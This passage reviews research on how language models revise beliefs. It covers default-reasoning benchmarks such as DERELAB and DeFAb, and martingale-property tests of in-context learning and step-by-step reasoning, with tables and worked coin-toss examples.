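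Prompting a model to reason step by step lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 percentage points among the 18 models that scored above 75% without it. Three models, two versions of Llama 2 and one of Yi, lost more than 30 points each. Without them, the average drop was 5.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o improved, by 5 and 17 points. In a sample of the wrong answers, Kirkpatrick and Sterken found models treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or rejecting a default conclusion because it was not certain.

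Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown's DEFREASING (2025) is larger, with about 95,000 questions, but covers only five rules of default reasoning. It tested 12 models.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) examines what a model does with its own earlier answers, which neither benchmark shows. A program generates conversations that reveal one fact at a time. After each fact, it asks the model whether a certain statement holds and computes the right answer. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and its earlier answers stay in the conversation. The facts concern invented things with names like "Kitylu", so the model can't rely on what it remembers from training.

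Nine models were run on 900 conversations. The table shows how often three of the models answered default reasoning questions correctly just after answering "yes".

| Model | After a fact that supports "yes" | After a fact that defeats "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 70% | 14.9% |

The first column of results shows how often a model drops a conclusion after receiving a fact that supports it. This is the closest available measure of cautious monotonicity, but it is inexact because the model need not have already concluded the supporting fact. Models can also drop conclusions after receiving irrelevant facts. In one kind of task, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts, and GPT-5.1 after less than 1%.

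The second column shows the opposite failure, in which a model keeps a conclusion it should withdraw. GPT-5.1 almost never changed "yes" to the right answer. A model that never changes its answers would pass the three-prompt test every time, so the test also needs cases where the added fact should reverse the conclusion.

Models often correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but did not change their answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts correctly. An operator could check whether a model's earlier answers keep it from changing its conclusion by asking the final question in a new conversation that contains the facts but not those answers.

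In one model, Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning reduced the gap between the two columns from 67 points to less than 1. This seems to conflict with Kirkpatrick and Sterken's result, but their models were older, and most had not been trained to reason at length. Sadhu and colleagues' task also depends more on tracking which rules apply than on judging what counts as a reasonable default. GPT-5.1 is about a year old and ran without extended reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

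When a model does revise its beliefs, it may also give up predictions that it should keep. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tests this with small theories built from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. An observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions, and the model must write an exception that withdraws this prediction but keeps all the others. A program then recomputes all the theory's predictions. Of the 336 tasks, 36 are of this kind, and in the others the model must supply a missing fact or rule.

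Cooper and colleagues ran six models with two styles of prompt. Two of the models solved every task. The other four failed 1,054 of 2,688 attempts, but in 1,018 of these the answer was too long or broke the required format. No valid revision removed a prediction that should have stayed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because simple programs also solve every task. If a theory predicts that birds fly and someone observes a penguin that doesn't, an exception for that one penguin passes the test, even though the theory will be wrong about the next penguin. Cooper and colleagues are developing a version in which the exception must also cover similar cases.

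### Average beliefs and the martingale property

Tests with yes-or-no answers miss gradual changes in confidence. For a model that outputs probabilities, Bayes' rule provides a related standard. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and before tossing it we treat every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss lands heads, which is 0.6 after two heads in three tosses.

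Suppose that instead of tossing the coin again, we draw an imaginary fourth toss from this prediction and add it to the data.

| Imaginary toss | Chance of drawing it | New probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| Tails | 0.4 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The average of the new probabilities is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as the probability before the imaginary toss. The average stays at 0.6 after any number of imaginary tosses. This is called the martingale property.

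The property holds only if we draw the answer at random. If we always add the more likely result, heads, the probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.667, then to 0.714, and so on towards 1. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore become overconfident if it treated its own best guesses as observations.

The martingale property does not imply cautious monotonicity. The earlier vote among three rules has the martingale property, yet adding Ann's predicted repayment reverses its prediction for Bob. Ann has a 60% probability of repaying, and Bob has a 35% probability. Bob's probability rises to 35/60, or 58%, if Ann repays and falls to zero if she defaults, so its average is still 35%. Conversely, a model can predict heads throughout and violate the martingale property, if its probability of heads drifts from 60% to 90%.

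In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use a medical trial to explain why the property matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients. It asks a language model to fill in the rest, then uses the completed data to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's average prediction changes as it fills in results, the decision depends on data the model invented. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

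They gave models 50 coin tosses, had them generate more, and compared the results with a Bayesian reference model. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of the reference, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. When they generated 100, more models fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. One reason for drift in long sequences is that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100.

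*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that models' predictions are close to Bayesian on average. It accepts that changing the order of the examples changes the predictions, which would not happen with an exact Bayesian reasoner on this kind of data. After 256 coin tosses, the average gap for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was 0.020 bits per prediction, the same as if the Bayesian probability were 50% and the model gave 58%. A gap this size matters little if the operator uses the probabilities directly, but it can reverse a predicted label when the probability is near the cut-off.

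A model also adds its own conclusions to the prompt when it reasons in words. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model rated how strongly the reasoning at each step supported a given answer, from 0 to 1. They then measured whether the starting belief predicted the direction of later changes, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian reasoner.

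In 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions, a stronger initial belief predicted a larger move in the same direction. The score for this effect averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts 50 points higher than another gains about 5 points more at every step. Random errors in the estimate of the starting belief would lower the score, so they can't explain this result. However, a judge that gives more extreme ratings to longer arguments would raise it. Two people who rated a small sample mostly agreed with the judge, but they may share this tendency. On forecasting questions, setups with larger scores had less accurate final predictions.

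Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026) that the drift can be temporary. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. Llama's average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it.

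The answers Llama settled on were often worse than its first ones. On a test of commonsense questions, its accuracy was 78% when it answered directly and 50% when Kim and colleagues took the answer from its repeated attempts. Some of this loss may come from the instruction to keep answering, which included a sample list of letters. When Kim and colleagues put five independently generated answers in the prompt before its repeated attempts, the drift mostly disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%.

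They also fine-tuned the models so that their early predictions matched their later ones, which reduced the drift further with little change in accuracy. Kim and colleagues caution that this makes a model's beliefs stable whether or not they are correct.
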